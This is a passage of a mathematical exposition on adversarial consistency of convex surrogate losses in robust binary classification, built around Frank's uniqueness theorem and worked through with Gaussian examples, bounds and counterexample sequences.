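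The adversarial Bayes classifier can be unique up to degeneracy even when one optimal attack has ties. In Frank's example at ε = 1/4, the adversary could instead move the class −1 points between 0 and 1/4 to the right by 1/4, which puts them among the class +1 points between 1/4 and 1/2. It would also move two-thirds of those class +1 points to the right by 1/4. Both classes would then have density 1/5 between 1/4 and 1/2. Together with its mirror image, this attack forces an error of 1/10, so it is also optimal, but its tied region has mass 1/5. Another optimal attack has no ties, so the classifier is still unique up to degeneracy. This calculation is also new. On the ball, every optimal attack has ties. Each class has mass 1/2 there, and the adversary can force an error of 1/2 only if the two moved distributions coincide, which makes η* = 1/2 everywhere.

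### Why the tests agree

The proof compares two adversarial Bayes classifiers A₁ and A₂ through their intersection I and their union U. Let D = U − I be the region where they disagree. Since I and U are also optimal, complementary slackness applies to both, and

P0(U^ε) − P0(I^ε) = P0*(U) − P0*(I) = P0*(D).

Similarly, the robust error from class +1 is P1*(D) larger for I than for U. I and U have equal total robust error, so P0*(D) = P1*(D).

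Suppose first that P*(D) = 0. Then each class contributes the same robust error under I as under U. Any set E between them satisfies I^ε ⊂ E^ε ⊂ U^ε, and the complements are nested in the opposite order, so each class contributes that same error under E. Every such E is therefore optimal, which means A₁ and A₂ are equivalent up to degeneracy.

For the converse, suppose that A₁ and A₂ are equivalent, and assume for simplicity that D is an open set. Split D into its points with rational coordinates, D₁, and the remaining points, D₂. All the sets between I and U are optimal, including I ∪ D₁ and I ∪ D₂. Each part of D comes arbitrarily close to every point of D, so for ε > 0 the thickened sets D₁^ε, D₂^ε and D^ε are all equal. Hence I ∪ D₁, I ∪ D₂ and U have the same robust error from class −1, and by complementary slackness they also have the same mass under P0*. It follows that

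P0*(D₁) = P0*(D₂) = P0*(D) = P0*(D₁) + P0*(D₂),

which is possible only if all of them are zero. Since P1*(D) equals P0*(D), P*(D) is zero as well. If D is not open, its boundary points need a separate argument. The boundary of a thickened set has zero volume, so when the data have a density, relabelling the boundary of an adversarial Bayes classifier never changes its robust error. For data concentrated at single points this step can fail, and the definition then behaves badly.

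Two adversarial Bayes classifiers are thus equivalent exactly when P*(D) = 0, which happens exactly when I and U have the same robust error from class −1. Applying this to all pairs shows that the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy exactly when P0(A^ε) is the same for every adversarial Bayes classifier A. This uniqueness also holds whenever an optimal attack has no ties, because D can have positive mass under P* only inside the tied region.

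To show that uniqueness guarantees an attack without ties, Frank uses a particular optimal attack from *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification*. This attack has an associated function η̂, defined on the whole space, that equals η* wherever the moved data lie. Within each point's ε-ball, the attack moves class −1 points to where η̂ is highest and class +1 points to where it is lowest. The adversary can make the classifier {η̂ > 1/2} misclassify a class −1 point exactly when the largest value of η̂ within reach exceeds 1/2, and then the attack does move the point into the set. The same reasoning applies to class +1, so complementary slackness holds and {η̂ > 1/2} is an adversarial Bayes classifier. So is {η̂ ≥ 1/2}. The two disagree exactly where η̂ = 1/2, so if uniqueness makes them equivalent, that region has mass zero under P*.

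For this particular attack, the tied region therefore has mass zero if and only if the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy, as Frank points out in the paper on consistency. Among the adversarial Bayes classifiers, {η̂ > 1/2} has the smallest robust error from class −1 and {η̂ ≥ 1/2} has the largest. By complementary slackness, these errors differ by P0*(η* = 1/2), which is half the mass of the tied region because the two classes are equally likely there. On the ball, the tied region contains all the data, so the difference is 1/2.

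## Why uniqueness decides whether a convex loss works

For a convex loss, predictions close to zero are almost optimal wherever the two labels are equally likely. After the adversary has moved the data, the places where this happens (η* = 1/2) form the tied region. If that region has mass zero, predictions near zero are suboptimal almost everywhere, so a function whose surrogate risk is close to the minimum can make few avoidable robust errors. If it has positive mass, a function can stay near zero there and switch sign arbitrarily often. Frank's consistency theorem formalizes this argument.

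### The theorem and an unstated assumption

Suppose that the data have a density and the loss φ satisfies C_φ*(1/2) = φ(0), as every convex loss does. Frank proved that φ is then adversarially consistent for P0 and P1 if and only if the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy.

The condition depends on the data, the perturbation radius and the norm, but not on φ. For a given distribution and radius, the hinge, logistic and exponential losses are therefore either all adversarially consistent or all inconsistent, so switching between them can't restore consistency. The sigmoid loss also belongs to this group because it satisfies C_φ*(1/2) = φ(0), although it isn't convex. Predicting 0 always gives an expected loss of φ(0), so C_φ*(1/2) can't exceed φ(0). The theorem therefore excludes only losses with C_φ*(1/2) < φ(0), which Frank and Niles-Weed had already shown to be adversarially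 consistent for every distribution.

Both halves of the proof also assume that φ is consistent in the ordinary sense. The theorem's statement omits this assumption, but the result is false without it, as a counterexample not in the paper shows. Suppose φ is the kinked convex loss of Bartlett and colleagues, and the data are uniform on an interval with η = 0.6 throughout. Every classifier has error at least 0.4 without an attack, and labelling everything +1 has error 0.4 even under attack, so doing nothing is an optimal attack. This attack has no ties, so the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy. Yet the constant functions −1/n are a minimising sequence for the surrogate risk without an attack, and they mislabel 60% of the data. The same is true under attack, because moving a point doesn't change the value of a constant function. The hinge, logistic and exponential losses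 satisfy the extra assumption, so the theorem holds for them as stated.

The theorem replaces a question about sequences of functions with the question of whether the best robust classifier is unique. The paper on consistency leaves open which general conditions guarantee uniqueness, so the theorem alone doesn't establish Frank's claim, in her later work on risk bounds, that failures of consistency are "rather atypical".

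### Two conditions on every minimising sequence

The first half of the proof shows that uniqueness implies consistency. It begins with an attack (P0*, P1*) that forces the highest possible surrogate loss, meaning that it maximises the average of C_φ*(η′) over the moved data. By the minimax theorem for surrogate losses, this maximum equals the minimum of R_φ^ε. Hence, for every function f,

R_φ^ε(f) ≥ ∫ φ(f) dP1* + ∫ φ(−f) dP0* = ∫ C_φ(η*, f) dP* ≥ ∫ C_φ*(η*) dP* = min R_φ^ε.

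The first inequality holds because the loss at an attacked data point can't exceed the worst loss within the original point's ε-ball. The second holds because no prediction has a lower expected loss than the best one.

Now let f_n be a minimising sequence. The left end of the chain tends to the right end, so the gap in each inequality must vanish. This gives two conditions:

∫ C_φ(η*, f_n) dP* → ∫ C_φ*(η*) dP*;

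∫ S_ε(φ(f_n)) dP1 − ∫ φ(f_n) dP1* → 0, and the same holds for class −1 with −f_n, P0 and P0* in place of f_n, P1 and P1*.

The first condition is that f_n makes nearly optimal predictions on the moved data. The second is that the attack, which is the same for every n, raises the surrogate loss of f_n nearly as much as any attack can. These are approximate versions of the complementary slackness conditions that hold exactly for an adversarial Bayes classifier.

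Each condition concerns an average of non-negative quantities, so the quantities must be small except on a small share of the data. For instance, suppose the attack moves a class +1 point from x to x′. The worst loss in the ball around x is at least the loss at x′, and the difference between them falls below any fixed positive amount once n is large enough, except on a small share of class +1.

The attack has to be optimal for the surrogate loss, and an attack that forces the most error may not be. In Frank's example with class −1 in the middle of [−1, 1], two attacks force the maximum error of 1/10 at ε = 1/4. This report adds the comparison of their surrogate losses. The first attack creates overlaps of total length 1/2 in which the class densities are 1/5 and 3/5. The second makes both densities 1/5 over the same total length. An overlap forces an exponential loss of 2√(p0p1) per unit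 length, so the first attack forces a loss of about 0.35 and the second forces 0.2. The second attack, which creates ties between the classes, is therefore not optimal for the exponential loss, and the two conditions need not hold for it.

Frank avoids the problem by using the attack constructed in *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification*. The same attack forces the most error and, for every φ, the most surrogate loss. For data with a density, its tied region has mass zero exactly when the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy.

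### A minimum distance from zero

The next step uses only the loss function. Fix r > 0 and consider a point where η* is at least 1/2 + r. For a minimising sequence to have low robust error, it isn't enough that f_n is positive there. If f_n were positive but tiny, the adversary might find a negative value nearby at almost no change in loss. Frank therefore proves that small positive predictions are also costly. There are constants α_r > 0 and k_r > 0, with φ(α_r) < φ(0), such that

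C_φ(η, α) − C_φ*(η) ≥ k_r whenever η ≥ 1/2 + r and α ≤ α_r.

By symmetry, the same holds when η ≤ 1/2 − r and α ≥ −α_r.

For the hinge loss, one can take α_r = 1/2 and k_r = r. When α is between −1 and 1, the expected hinge loss is 1 − (2η − 1)α. For η > 1/2, the best prediction is 1, so the expected loss at α exceeds the minimum by (2η − 1)(1 − α). If η ≥ 1/2 + r and α ≤ 1/2, this excess is at least 2r · 1/2 = r, and it is even larger for predictions below −1. The table gives suitable constants for the three standard losses at r = 0.1, where η is at least 0.6 or at most 0.4. These numbers are not in the paper.

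| Loss | Best prediction at η = 0.6 | α_r | φ(0) − φ(α_r) | k_r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Logistic | 0.41 | 0.2 | 0.095 | 0.005 |
| Exponential | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.005 |

In general, the constants exist because φ is consistent in the ordinary sense. Imagine data on which η has the same value, above 1/2, everywhere. If some α ≤ 0 minimised C_φ(η, ·), the constant function α would minimise the surrogate risk on those data while giving every point the wrong label. So every best prediction for η > 1/2 is positive. Best predictions also never decrease as η grows. To see this, compare two label probabilities η₁ < η₂:

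C_φ(η₂, α) = C_φ(η₁, α) + (η₂ − η₁)(φ(α) − φ(−α)).

The last term never increases with α. A prediction below the smallest minimiser for η₁ is worse than that minimiser for η₁, and its last term is at least as large, so it is not optimal for η₂ either.

We choose α_r slightly below the smallest optimal prediction for η = 1/2 + r. No prediction α ≤ α_r is then optimal for any η ≥ 1/2 + r, so the excess C_φ(η, α) − C_φ*(η) is positive for all these pairs (η, α). The set of pairs is compact if we include α = −∞, and the excess is continuous on it, so the excess has a positive minimum, k_r. The argument fails for the kinked loss because its optimal prediction at η = 0.6 is zero.

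### Why the adversary can't change the sign

Suppose that the tied region has mass zero, and let δ be a small positive number. The points where η* is within r of 1/2 shrink to the tied region as r decreases, so for some r > 0 they have mass below δ. This choice fixes α_r and k_r. By the two conditions on minimising sequences, the following then hold for all large n:

- Apart from a mass of at most δ, f_n > α_r where η* ≥ 1/2 + r, and f_n < −α_r where η* ≤ 1/2 − r.
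- Apart from another mass of at most δ, the worst loss within reach of a class +1 point exceeds the loss at its moved position by less than φ(0) − φ(α_r).

If the adversary can turn a class +1 point x into an error, then f_n ≤ 0 somewhere in the ball around x, so the worst loss in the ball is at least φ(0). Outside the exceptional mass, the loss at the moved position x′ is then greater than φ(α_r), which means f_n(x′) < α_r. But f_n exceeds α_r at almost all points where η* ≥ 1/2 + r, and few points have η* within r of 1/2. So x′ lies where η* ≤ 1/2 − r, except for a mass of at most 3δ. The best label for the moved data there is −1, so even the best classifier makes an error on x.

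Since δ can be as small as one likes, the share of class +1 errors satisfies

lim sup P1({f_n ≤ 0}^ε) ≤ P1*(η* ≤ 1/2).

The same reasoning for class −1 gives

lim sup P0({f_n ≥ 0}^ε) ≤ P0*(η* ≥ 1/2).

When there are no ties, the right-hand sides add up to the average of min(η*, 1 − η*) over the moved data. Every classifier has at least this much error under the attack, so this average can't exceed the minimum of R^ε. The robust error of f_n therefore converges to this minimum.

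Frank's proof needs a density only to deduce the absence of ties from uniqueness. If an attack that forces the most surrogate loss has no ties, every loss that is consistent in the ordinary sense is also adversarially consistent, even when the data sit on isolated points. The proof gives no rate of convergence, because how large n must be depends on how much of the moved data has η* close to 1/2, which the proof doesn't bound.

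### An upper bound on the failure

At a tied point, the lower bound on |f_n| disappears because zero is an optimal prediction for a convex loss. Suppose the attack moves a class +1 point to a tied point x′ where f_n is tiny and positive. A negative value elsewhere in the ball barely raises the loss, so the condition on the attack doesn't rule out such a value. The same can happen with the signs reversed for a class −1 point that the attack moves to x′. f_n can then misclassify both points under attack, although any classifier for the moved data would label one correctly.

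The limits for the two classes hold even when there are ties. The only change to the proof is that r must make it rare for η* to be within r of 1/2 without equaling 1/2. This is always possible, because the set of such points shrinks to the empty set as r decreases. A misclassified class +1 point may now be in the tied region after it is moved, but the bound P1*(η* ≤ 1/2) already includes that region. The same is true for class −1.

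Adding the two limits gives

lim sup R^ε(f_n) ≤ P1*(η* ≤ 1/2) + P0*(η* ≥ 1/2) = ∫ min(η*, 1 − η*) dP* + ½ P*(η* = 1/2).

The extra term appears because the sum counts the whole mass of the tied region as errors, while a classifier for the moved data gets half of it right. Since the integral is at most the minimum of R^ε, every minimising sequence satisfies

**lim sup R^ε(f_n) − min R^ε ≤ ½ P*(η* = 1/2).**

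Frank does not state this bound, but it follows from her proof as above. It holds for every loss that is consistent in the ordinary sense and for every distribution, with or without a density.

On the ball where the two classes are identical, the tied region contains all the data, so the bound is 1/2. The functions with an isolated negative value at the centre reach this bound, but in one dimension the straight lines (x + b)/n with 0 < b ≤ 2ε have a smaller excess. The bound limits the excess of the worst minimising sequence and doesn't determine which sequence a training algorithm will follow.

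If 2% of the data lies in such a ball and some classifier labels the rest without robust error, the bound is 0.01, which matches the direct calculation.

Any attack that forces the most surrogate loss gives a valid bound, so the best one to use is the attack with the fewest ties. The hinge loss has C_φ*(η) = 2 min(η, 1 − η), so an attack that forces the most error also forces the most hinge loss. In Frank's example at ε = 1/4, the hinge loss bound is 0.1 using the attack with a tied mass of 1/5 and zero using the attack without ties.

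### A sequence that fails when uniqueness fails

To prove the other half of the theorem, Frank constructs a minimising sequence whose robust error is too high. The construction requires a minimiser of the adversarial surrogate risk that equals zero on a large enough region.

Frank replaces η with the function η̂, which belongs to the same attack and equals η* on the moved data. Let a(η) be the smallest best prediction for label probability η, except that a(1/2) = 0. Zero is a best prediction at 1/2 because C_φ*(1/2) = φ(0), although the smallest one for the hinge loss is −1.

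The function a(η̂(x)) minimises R_φ^ε. Since a never decreases, the lowest prediction within reach of a class +1 point is at the place where η̂ is lowest, and the attack moves the point there. Similarly, the attack moves each class −1 point to the highest prediction within reach. The adversarial surrogate risk of a(η̂) therefore equals its ordinary surrogate risk on the moved data:

R_φ^ε(a(η̂)) = ∫ C_φ(η*, a(η*)) dP* = ∫ C_φ*(η*) dP*.

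The last expression is the loss that the attack forces on every function, so no function can have a lower risk.

Let A_min = {η̂ > 1/2} and A_max = {η̂ ≥ 1/2}, the optimal classifiers with the smallest and the largest robust error from class −1. If the adversarial Bayes classifier isn't unique up to degeneracy, A_min and A_max are not equivalent, and so by definition some set Ã between them is not optimal. Frank then defines f_n as follows:

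- where η̂(x) ≠ 1/2, f_n(x) = a(η̂(x));
- where η̂(x) = 1/2 and x is in Ã, f_n(x) = 1/n;
- where η̂(x) = 1/2 and x is not in Ã, f_n(x) = −1/n.

The best prediction is positive where η > 1/2 and negative where η < 1/2, so f_n is positive exactly on Ã. The robust error of f_n is therefore R^ε(Ã) for every n, which is above the minimum.

The surrogate risk, on the other hand, does approach its minimum. Replacing a(η̂) by f_n changes the prediction only where η̂ = 1/2, and only from 0 to ±1/n. If a data point's ball does not meet that region, its worst loss stays the same. If the ball does meet it, the worst loss was already at least φ(0), and it rises by at most φ(−1/n) − φ(0). Averaging over the data gives

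R_φ^ε(f_n) ≤ min R_φ^ε + φ(−1/n) − φ(0).

The difference on the right tends to zero because φ is continuous. For the hinge loss it is 1/n. (Frank reaches the same limit by a dominated convergence argument.)

For some losses, f_n may take infinite values. For example, the exponential loss has no finite best prediction where η̂ = 1. Frank truncates such functions at ±N for a large N. This doesn't change any signs, so the robust error stays the same. As N grows, the surrogate risk of the truncated function tends to that of the original.

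### What the density is needed for

For f_n to be almost optimal, Ã must differ from A_min only where η̂ = 1/2, because that is where predictions of ±1/n barely increase the loss. Non-uniqueness guarantees only that some pair of optimal classifiers isn't equivalent, and that might not be the pair needed here. Frank uses the density to show that if any two optimal classifiers aren't equivalent, then A_min and A_max aren't either.

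Conversely, suppose that the data have a density and that A_min and A_max are equivalent up to degeneracy. They then have the same robust error from class −1. Every other adversarial Bayes classifier has a class −1 error between theirs, so it has that error too. This makes it equivalent to A_min, so the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy. The argument doesn't apply when the data sit on isolated points, because equivalence up to degeneracy may then not be transitive.

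Frank illustrates the construction with two bell curves of equal width and equal weight, with means μ0 < μ1. At a large enough radius ε, both ∅ and ℝ are optimal, and the function that is zero everywhere minimises the surrogate risk. The sequence of functions equal to 1/n at x = 1 and −1/n everywhere else then shows that the surrogate is not consistent for this distribution. The paper gives the condition on the radius as ε ≤ (μ1 − μ0)/2, but the rest of the paper makes clear that this is a misprint for ε ≥ (μ1 − μ0)/2.

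The size of the failure depends on Ã. Suppose the means are −1 and 1, the standard deviation is 1 and ε = 1.5. If Ã is just the point x = 1, labelled +1, every class +1 point is an error, which contributes 1/2 to the robust error. The class −1 points within 1.5 of x = 1 are also errors and contribute about 0.15. The robust error is about 0.65, compared with a minimum of 0.5. If Ã is instead the set of rational numbers, the adversary can reach both labels from every point, and the robust error is 1.

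### The worst failure is exactly half the tied mass

If the data have a density and C_φ*(1/2) = φ(0), one can always choose Ã so that the failure reaches the upper bound. This result is also new, and its proof uses the idea behind the rational numbers in the last example.

Let G be the set of interior points of A_max that do not lie in the closure of A_min. G is open, and η̂ = 1/2 everywhere on it. The other points with η̂ = 1/2 lie on the boundary of A_min or of A_max. Because the data have a density, relabelling those boundaries never changes the robust error, so these points have mass zero under P*. All the P*-mass of the set where η̂ = 1/2 therefore lies in G.

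Let Ã consist of A_min together with the points of G whose coordinates are all rational. Since G is open, any data point within ε of G is within ε of both kinds of point in G. The adversary can therefore reach Ã whenever it can reach A_min ∪ G, and it can reach the complement of Ã whenever it can reach the complement of A_min. It follows that

P0(Ã^ε) = P0((A_min ∪ G)^ε) ≥ P0*(A_min ∪ G) = P0*(η* ≥ 1/2);

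P1((Ã^C)^ε) = P1((A_min^C)^ε) ≥ P1*(A_min^C) = P1*(η* ≤ 1/2).

The inequalities hold because any point that the attack moves into a set must have started within ε of it. As in the derivation of the upper bound, the right-hand sides add up to min R^ε + ½ P*(η* = 1/2). The sequence f_n built from this Ã therefore has an excess robust error of at least half the tied mass, and by the upper bound, exactly half.

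Rational coordinates shorten the proof, but the failure doesn't depend on them. Setting f_n(x) = sin(nx₁)/n on G, where x₁ is the first coordinate, gives the same robust error in the limit. As n grows, f_n oscillates so finely that the adversary can reach both signs from almost every data point within ε of G. Its values on G stay between −1/n and 1/n, so the surrogate risk still tends to its minimum.

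Half the tied mass is also the amount by which the robust error from class −1 differs between A_max and A_min. One can therefore calculate the worst failure without finding an attack:

worst limiting excess = P0(A_max^ε) − P0(A_min^ε).

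## Two bell curves of equal width: failure beyond a threshold radius

The worst limiting excess error, P0(A_max^ε) − P0(A_min^ε), is easy to calculate from the optimal classifiers. Frank gives a procedure that finds all of these classifiers for many distributions on the real line. The first example is two bell curves of equal width and equal weight, for which the procedure takes only a few lines of algebra. In this case, the usual convex losses are consistent below a certain radius and inconsistent at or above it. As before, the data have a density and ε is positive.

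### Long intervals are enough

A classifier on the line can be any Borel set, even one as irregular as the rationals. Frank proves that every adversarial Bayes classifier is equivalent up to degeneracy to a union of open intervals (a₁, b₁), (a₂, b₂), … in which every interval, and every gap between neighbouring intervals, is longer than 2ε. The search can therefore be restricted to such sets, which Frank calls *regular*. The outermost intervals may be infinitely long, and ∅ and ℝ also count as regular.

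The proof starts from the fact that short intervals, those of length at most 2ε, are degenerate in an optimal classifier. Frank builds two classifiers from the original one, A, because relabelling all short intervals at once would make two short neighbours swap labels. A₁ removes from A every short interval labelled +1, and A₂ adds to A every short interval labelled −1. All intervals of A₁ are then longer than 2ε, and so are all intervals outside A₂.

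The region where A₁ and A₂ disagree is degenerate, because a countable union of degenerate sets is degenerate. It consists of intervals and isolated points, which can take either label. Frank gives +1 to the pieces that touch an interval of A₁ and −1 to the others. Each piece then lengthens an interval that was already long enough, and no short intervals remain.

### Where the label can change

Let a be a left endpoint of a regular classifier, so that the label changes from −1 to +1 there. Every data point within ε of a counts as an error, whichever class it belongs to. The endpoints are more than 2ε apart, so the error strips around them don't overlap, and a small shift of a changes the errors only near a.

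Now move a to the right by a small distance t. Class +1 points just above a + ε come within reach of the region labelled −1, which adds about t·p1(a + ε) to the robust error. Class −1 points just above a − ε are no longer within reach of the region labelled +1, which removes about t·p0(a − ε). If the classifier is optimal, the two amounts must balance, since otherwise a shift in one direction or the other would lower the error. The same reasoning applies to a right endpoint b. If the densities are continuous at the points involved, then

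p1(a + ε) = p0(a − ε) and p1(b − ε) = p0(b + ε).

At ε = 0 both equations become p1 = p0, which holds wherever the ordinary Bayes classifier changes its label.

The equations also hold at endpoints where the error has a local maximum. To exclude these, Frank adds second-order conditions for differentiable densities:

p1′(a + ε) ≥ p0′(a − ε) and p0′(b + ε) ≥ p1′(b − ε).

Frank credits Trillos and Murray with showing earlier that if the densities are smooth and cross at finitely many points with different slopes, some adversarial Bayes classifier satisfies the two equations when ε is small enough. If we consider only regular sets, the equations are necessary at every radius.

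An endpoint need not satisfy the equations where a density jumps, so the jumps add candidates. In Frank's example with class −1 in the middle of [−1, 1], the densities jump at ±1/4, and the possible endpoints are ±1/4 ± ε.

### The four steps

1. Solve the equations for a and b, and discard solutions that violate the second-order conditions.
2. Form every regular set with these endpoints, including ∅ and ℝ.
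3. Work out which of these sets would be equivalent up to degeneracy if they were optimal.
4. Compare the robust errors of the sets that remain.

Some adversarial Bayes classifier always exists, and it is equivalent to a set on the list, so the sets on the list with the lowest robust error are optimal. The adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy exactly when these sets are all equivalent.

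The third step matters because two different regular sets can count as one. Frank gives an example in which the data occupy three blocks of width ε, centred at −2ε, 0 and 2ε:

| Block | Mass of class −1 | Mass of class +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 2/25 | 8/25 |
| Middle | 4/25 | 1/25 |
| Right | 8/25 | 2/25 |

One optimal classifier labels everything below −ε/2 as +1, and another labels everything below ε/2 as +1, so they disagree on the whole middle block. For both, the label changes at one end of the block, and the adversary can push every point in the block across that change. All the data in the block, 5/25 of the total, are therefore errors, and the minority classes in the outer blocks add 4/25, for a total of 9/25. Any other labelling of the middle block has the same robust error, because the outer blocks are at least ε away from it, so the two classifiers are equivalent.

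The third step is trivial for bell curves. Both labels have positive probability everywhere on the line, so equivalent adversarial Bayes classifiers can differ only at boundary points.

### Three candidates for two bell curves

Let each class have probability 1/2 and a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ. The mean is μ0 for class −1 and μ1 for class +1, where μ0 < μ1. Let m = (μ0 + μ1)/2 be the midpoint of the means and h = (μ1 − μ0)/2 be half the distance between them.

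The two curves have the same shape, so p1(a + ε) = p0(a − ε) holds exactly when a + ε is as far from μ1 as a − ε is from μ0:

|a + ε − μ1| = |a − ε − μ0|.

Unless ε = h, the only solution is a = m. The equation for b likewise has the single solution b = m.

The second-order conditions decide which of these can be an endpoint. If q is the common height of the two densities in the equation, the second derivative of the robust error is

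2(h − ε)q/σ² at a = m, and −2(h + ε)q/σ² at b = m.

The second expression is always negative, so no optimal regular classifier has a right endpoint. The first is positive for ε < h and negative for ε > h, so the left endpoint at m changes from a local minimum of the robust error to a local maximum as ε increases past h.

This leaves at most three candidates: the half-line (m, ∞), the whole line and the empty set. The whole line and the empty set each have robust error 1/2. Under the half-line, a class +1 point is an error if it lies below m + ε, and a class −1 point is an error if it lies above m − ε. By symmetry, both events have the same probability, and

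R^ε((m, ∞)) = Φ((ε − h)/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is at most z. This is below 1/2 for ε < h, equal to 1/2 at ε = h, and above it afterwards. No two of the three candidates are equivalent, so the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy if and only if ε < (μ1 − μ0)/2.

The last line of Frank's calculation gives the optimal half-line as (−∞, m), which is a misprint. That set mislabels most points of both classes, and its robust error is Φ((ε + h)/σ).

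At ε = h, the curve p1 shifted left by ε coincides with p0 shifted right by ε, so every a satisfies the first-order equation. A short calculation shows that (y, ∞) has robust error 1/2 for every y, so all these half-lines are optimal, as are ∅ and ℝ. Frank's example lists only the midpoint at this radius. For ε > h, only ∅ and ℝ are optimal, and relabelling even a single point raises the error. For ε < h, optimal classifiers can differ only in the label of m.

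Pydi and Jog calculated an optimal robust classifier for two equally weighted Gaussians in *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019). They matched points of one class with points of the other and constructed a classifier whose robust error equals the bound from that matching. This proves that the classifier is optimal but doesn't show whether others are too, which we need to know to determine consistency.

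### The radius at which the curves merge

The threshold follows from the optimal attack. For ε < h, this attack moves all of class −1 right by ε and all of class +1 left by ε. The moved classes are Gaussians with means μ0 + ε and μ1 − ε, and the best classifier for them is still the half-line from m. Its error on the moved data is Φ((ε − h)/σ), which equals its robust error, so both the attack and the classifier are optimal. In the moved data, the two labels are equally likely only at m, which has probability zero.

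Once ε reaches h, the adversary can move both curves by h so that they coincide, centered at m. No classifier can then do better than random guessing on the moved data. As with the identical classes on the ball, η* is 1/2 everywhere under every optimal attack. The tied region contains none of the data for ε < h and all of it for ε ≥ h.

The worst limiting excess error is half the tied mass, so it jumps from 0 to 1/2 at the threshold. The table shows this for means −1 and 1 and σ = 1, where h = 1.

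| ε | Error of the half-line | Error of ℝ or ∅ | Optimal | Worst limiting excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.309 | 0.5 | Half-line | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.460 | 0.5 | Half-line | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | All three | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.691 | 0.5 | ℝ and ∅ | 0.5 |

The lowest robust error changes continuously with ε, so the jump doesn't show in it, but the label probabilities on the moved data do approach 1/2 gradually. At ε = 0.9, η* is between 0.4 and 0.6 for about 96% of the moved data, and Frank's later linear bound on the rate of convergence doesn't apply, since it assumes that η* stays at least a fixed distance from 1/2.

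### A single neuron that fails

Frank's papers do not contain the calculations under this heading. Keep the means at −1 and 1 and σ = 1, so that m = 0, and let ε = 1.5. Consider the functions

f_n(x) = tanh(x)/n.

This is a neural network with a single hidden unit and output weight 1/n. It is smooth and increasing, without the isolated values or rapid oscillations of some earlier counterexamples.

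The values of f_n lie between −1/n and 1/n, so its adversarial surrogate risk tends to φ(0) as n grows. For a convex loss, φ(0) is the minimum, because the attack that merges the curves leaves the labels evenly split everywhere. The functions f_n are therefore a minimising sequence. For the hinge loss, the minimum is 1 and the surrogate risk of f_n is about 1 + 0.295/n, which is 1.003 at n = 100.

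But f_n is positive exactly on the half-line (0, ∞), so its robust error is Φ(0.5) = 0.69 for every n, while the optimum is 0.5. This half-line is the ordinary Bayes classifier, which mislabels 16% of the data without an attack, the lowest possible share. A function can therefore come arbitrarily close to minimising the adversarial surrogate risk while still classifying every point as if there were no adversary.

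Other functions with equally small values give very different results. All the sequences in the table drive the surrogate risk to its minimum for every convex loss.

| f_n(x) | Ordinary error | Robust error at ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/n | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| tanh(x − 2)/n | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| tanh(x − 1)/n | 0.26 | 0.62 |
| tanh(x)/n | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| tanh(−x)/n | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| sin(πx/ε)/n | 0.44 | 1 |

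In the second to fourth rows, the robust error rises as the boundary approaches the midpoint m. This agrees with the second-order condition, which makes m a local maximum when ε > h. The sine function from the case of identical classes has the largest limiting excess, 1/2.

These data are more realistic than the ball on which the classes are identical. An ordinary classifier labels 84% of them correctly, so a convex loss can fail even when the data are useful. As with the ball, though, no classifier can beat a coin toss under attack when the loss fails, and here the failure begins at the radius where that becomes true. Someone who cares about accuracy on unattacked data might well prefer the failing half-line to either of the optimal classifiers, but its robust error is much worse than that of giving every point the same label.

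### Unequal class weights

The threshold depends on the two classes having exactly the same weight. If class +1 instead has probability 0.51 and class −1 has probability 0.49, with the same means and standard deviation, the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy at every radius. The following calculation, also not in the published papers, proves this.

For ε ≥ 1, the adversary can still move both curves to the midpoint, but now η* = 0.51 everywhere. Every classifier has an error of at least 0.49 on the moved data, and labelling everything +1 achieves this bound, so the attack is optimal. There are no ties because η* is never 1/2, so the optimal classifier is unique by the optimal-attack test. If the weights are reversed, η* is 0.49 everywhere and the unique optimal classifier labels everything −1.

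For ε < 1, moving each class by ε towards the other is again an optimal attack. The moved curves cross at a single point, so the tied region has mass zero here too. The crossing point is also the endpoint of the optimal half-line. For a general class +1 weight λ, the equation p1(a + ε) = p0(a − ε) gives

a(ε) = m − σ² log(λ/(1 − λ)) / (2(h − ε)).

With λ = 0.51, this is about −0.02/(1 − ε), so the endpoint moves left as ε grows, slowly at first and then without limit as ε approaches 1.

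| ε | Points labelled +1 | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | x > −0.04 | 0.308 |
| 0.9 | x > −0.20 | 0.459 |
| 0.99 | x > −2.00 | 0.4899 |
| 1 or more | All | 0.49 |

With equal weights, the boundary stays at the midpoint until the radius reaches the threshold, where ∅ and ℝ tie with the half-line. With unequal weights, the half-line expands as the radius grows until it covers the whole line, and no other classifier ties with it at any radius.

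Frank briefly discusses unequal weights for curves that cross between their peaks and concludes that the endpoint must lie within ε of the ordinary Bayes boundary. The proposition used to support this conclusion only covers radii up to half the distance from that boundary to the nearer peak, or 0.49 in this example. By the formula above, the conclusion holds up to ε = 0.98 but fails between 0.98 and 1. At ε = 0.99, the endpoint is 1.98 from the ordinary boundary.

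Since uniqueness holds at every radius, the hinge, logistic and exponential losses are now adversarially consistent at every radius. At ε = 1.5, the surrogate risk of the functions tanh(x)/n still tends to φ(0), but they are no longer a minimising sequence because the best constant prediction for η = 0.51 has a lower risk, C_φ*(0.51). The difference is 0.02 for the hinge loss but only about 0.0002 for the logistic and exponential losses. The half-line's robust error, which made these losses inconsistent under equal weights, is 0.69, or 0.20 above the optimum. With the logistic or exponential loss, a model could have this robust error and still come within about 0.0002 of the lowest possible surrogate risk.

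The same argument works for any λ other than 1/2, because merging the curves makes η* equal to λ everywhere. Frank found in other examples that uniqueness often fails only at a few radii when the classes have unequal weights, and this is an extreme case of that pattern. Frank leaves a fuller explanation of the pattern as an open problem.

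## Data that are safe at every radius, or at all but one

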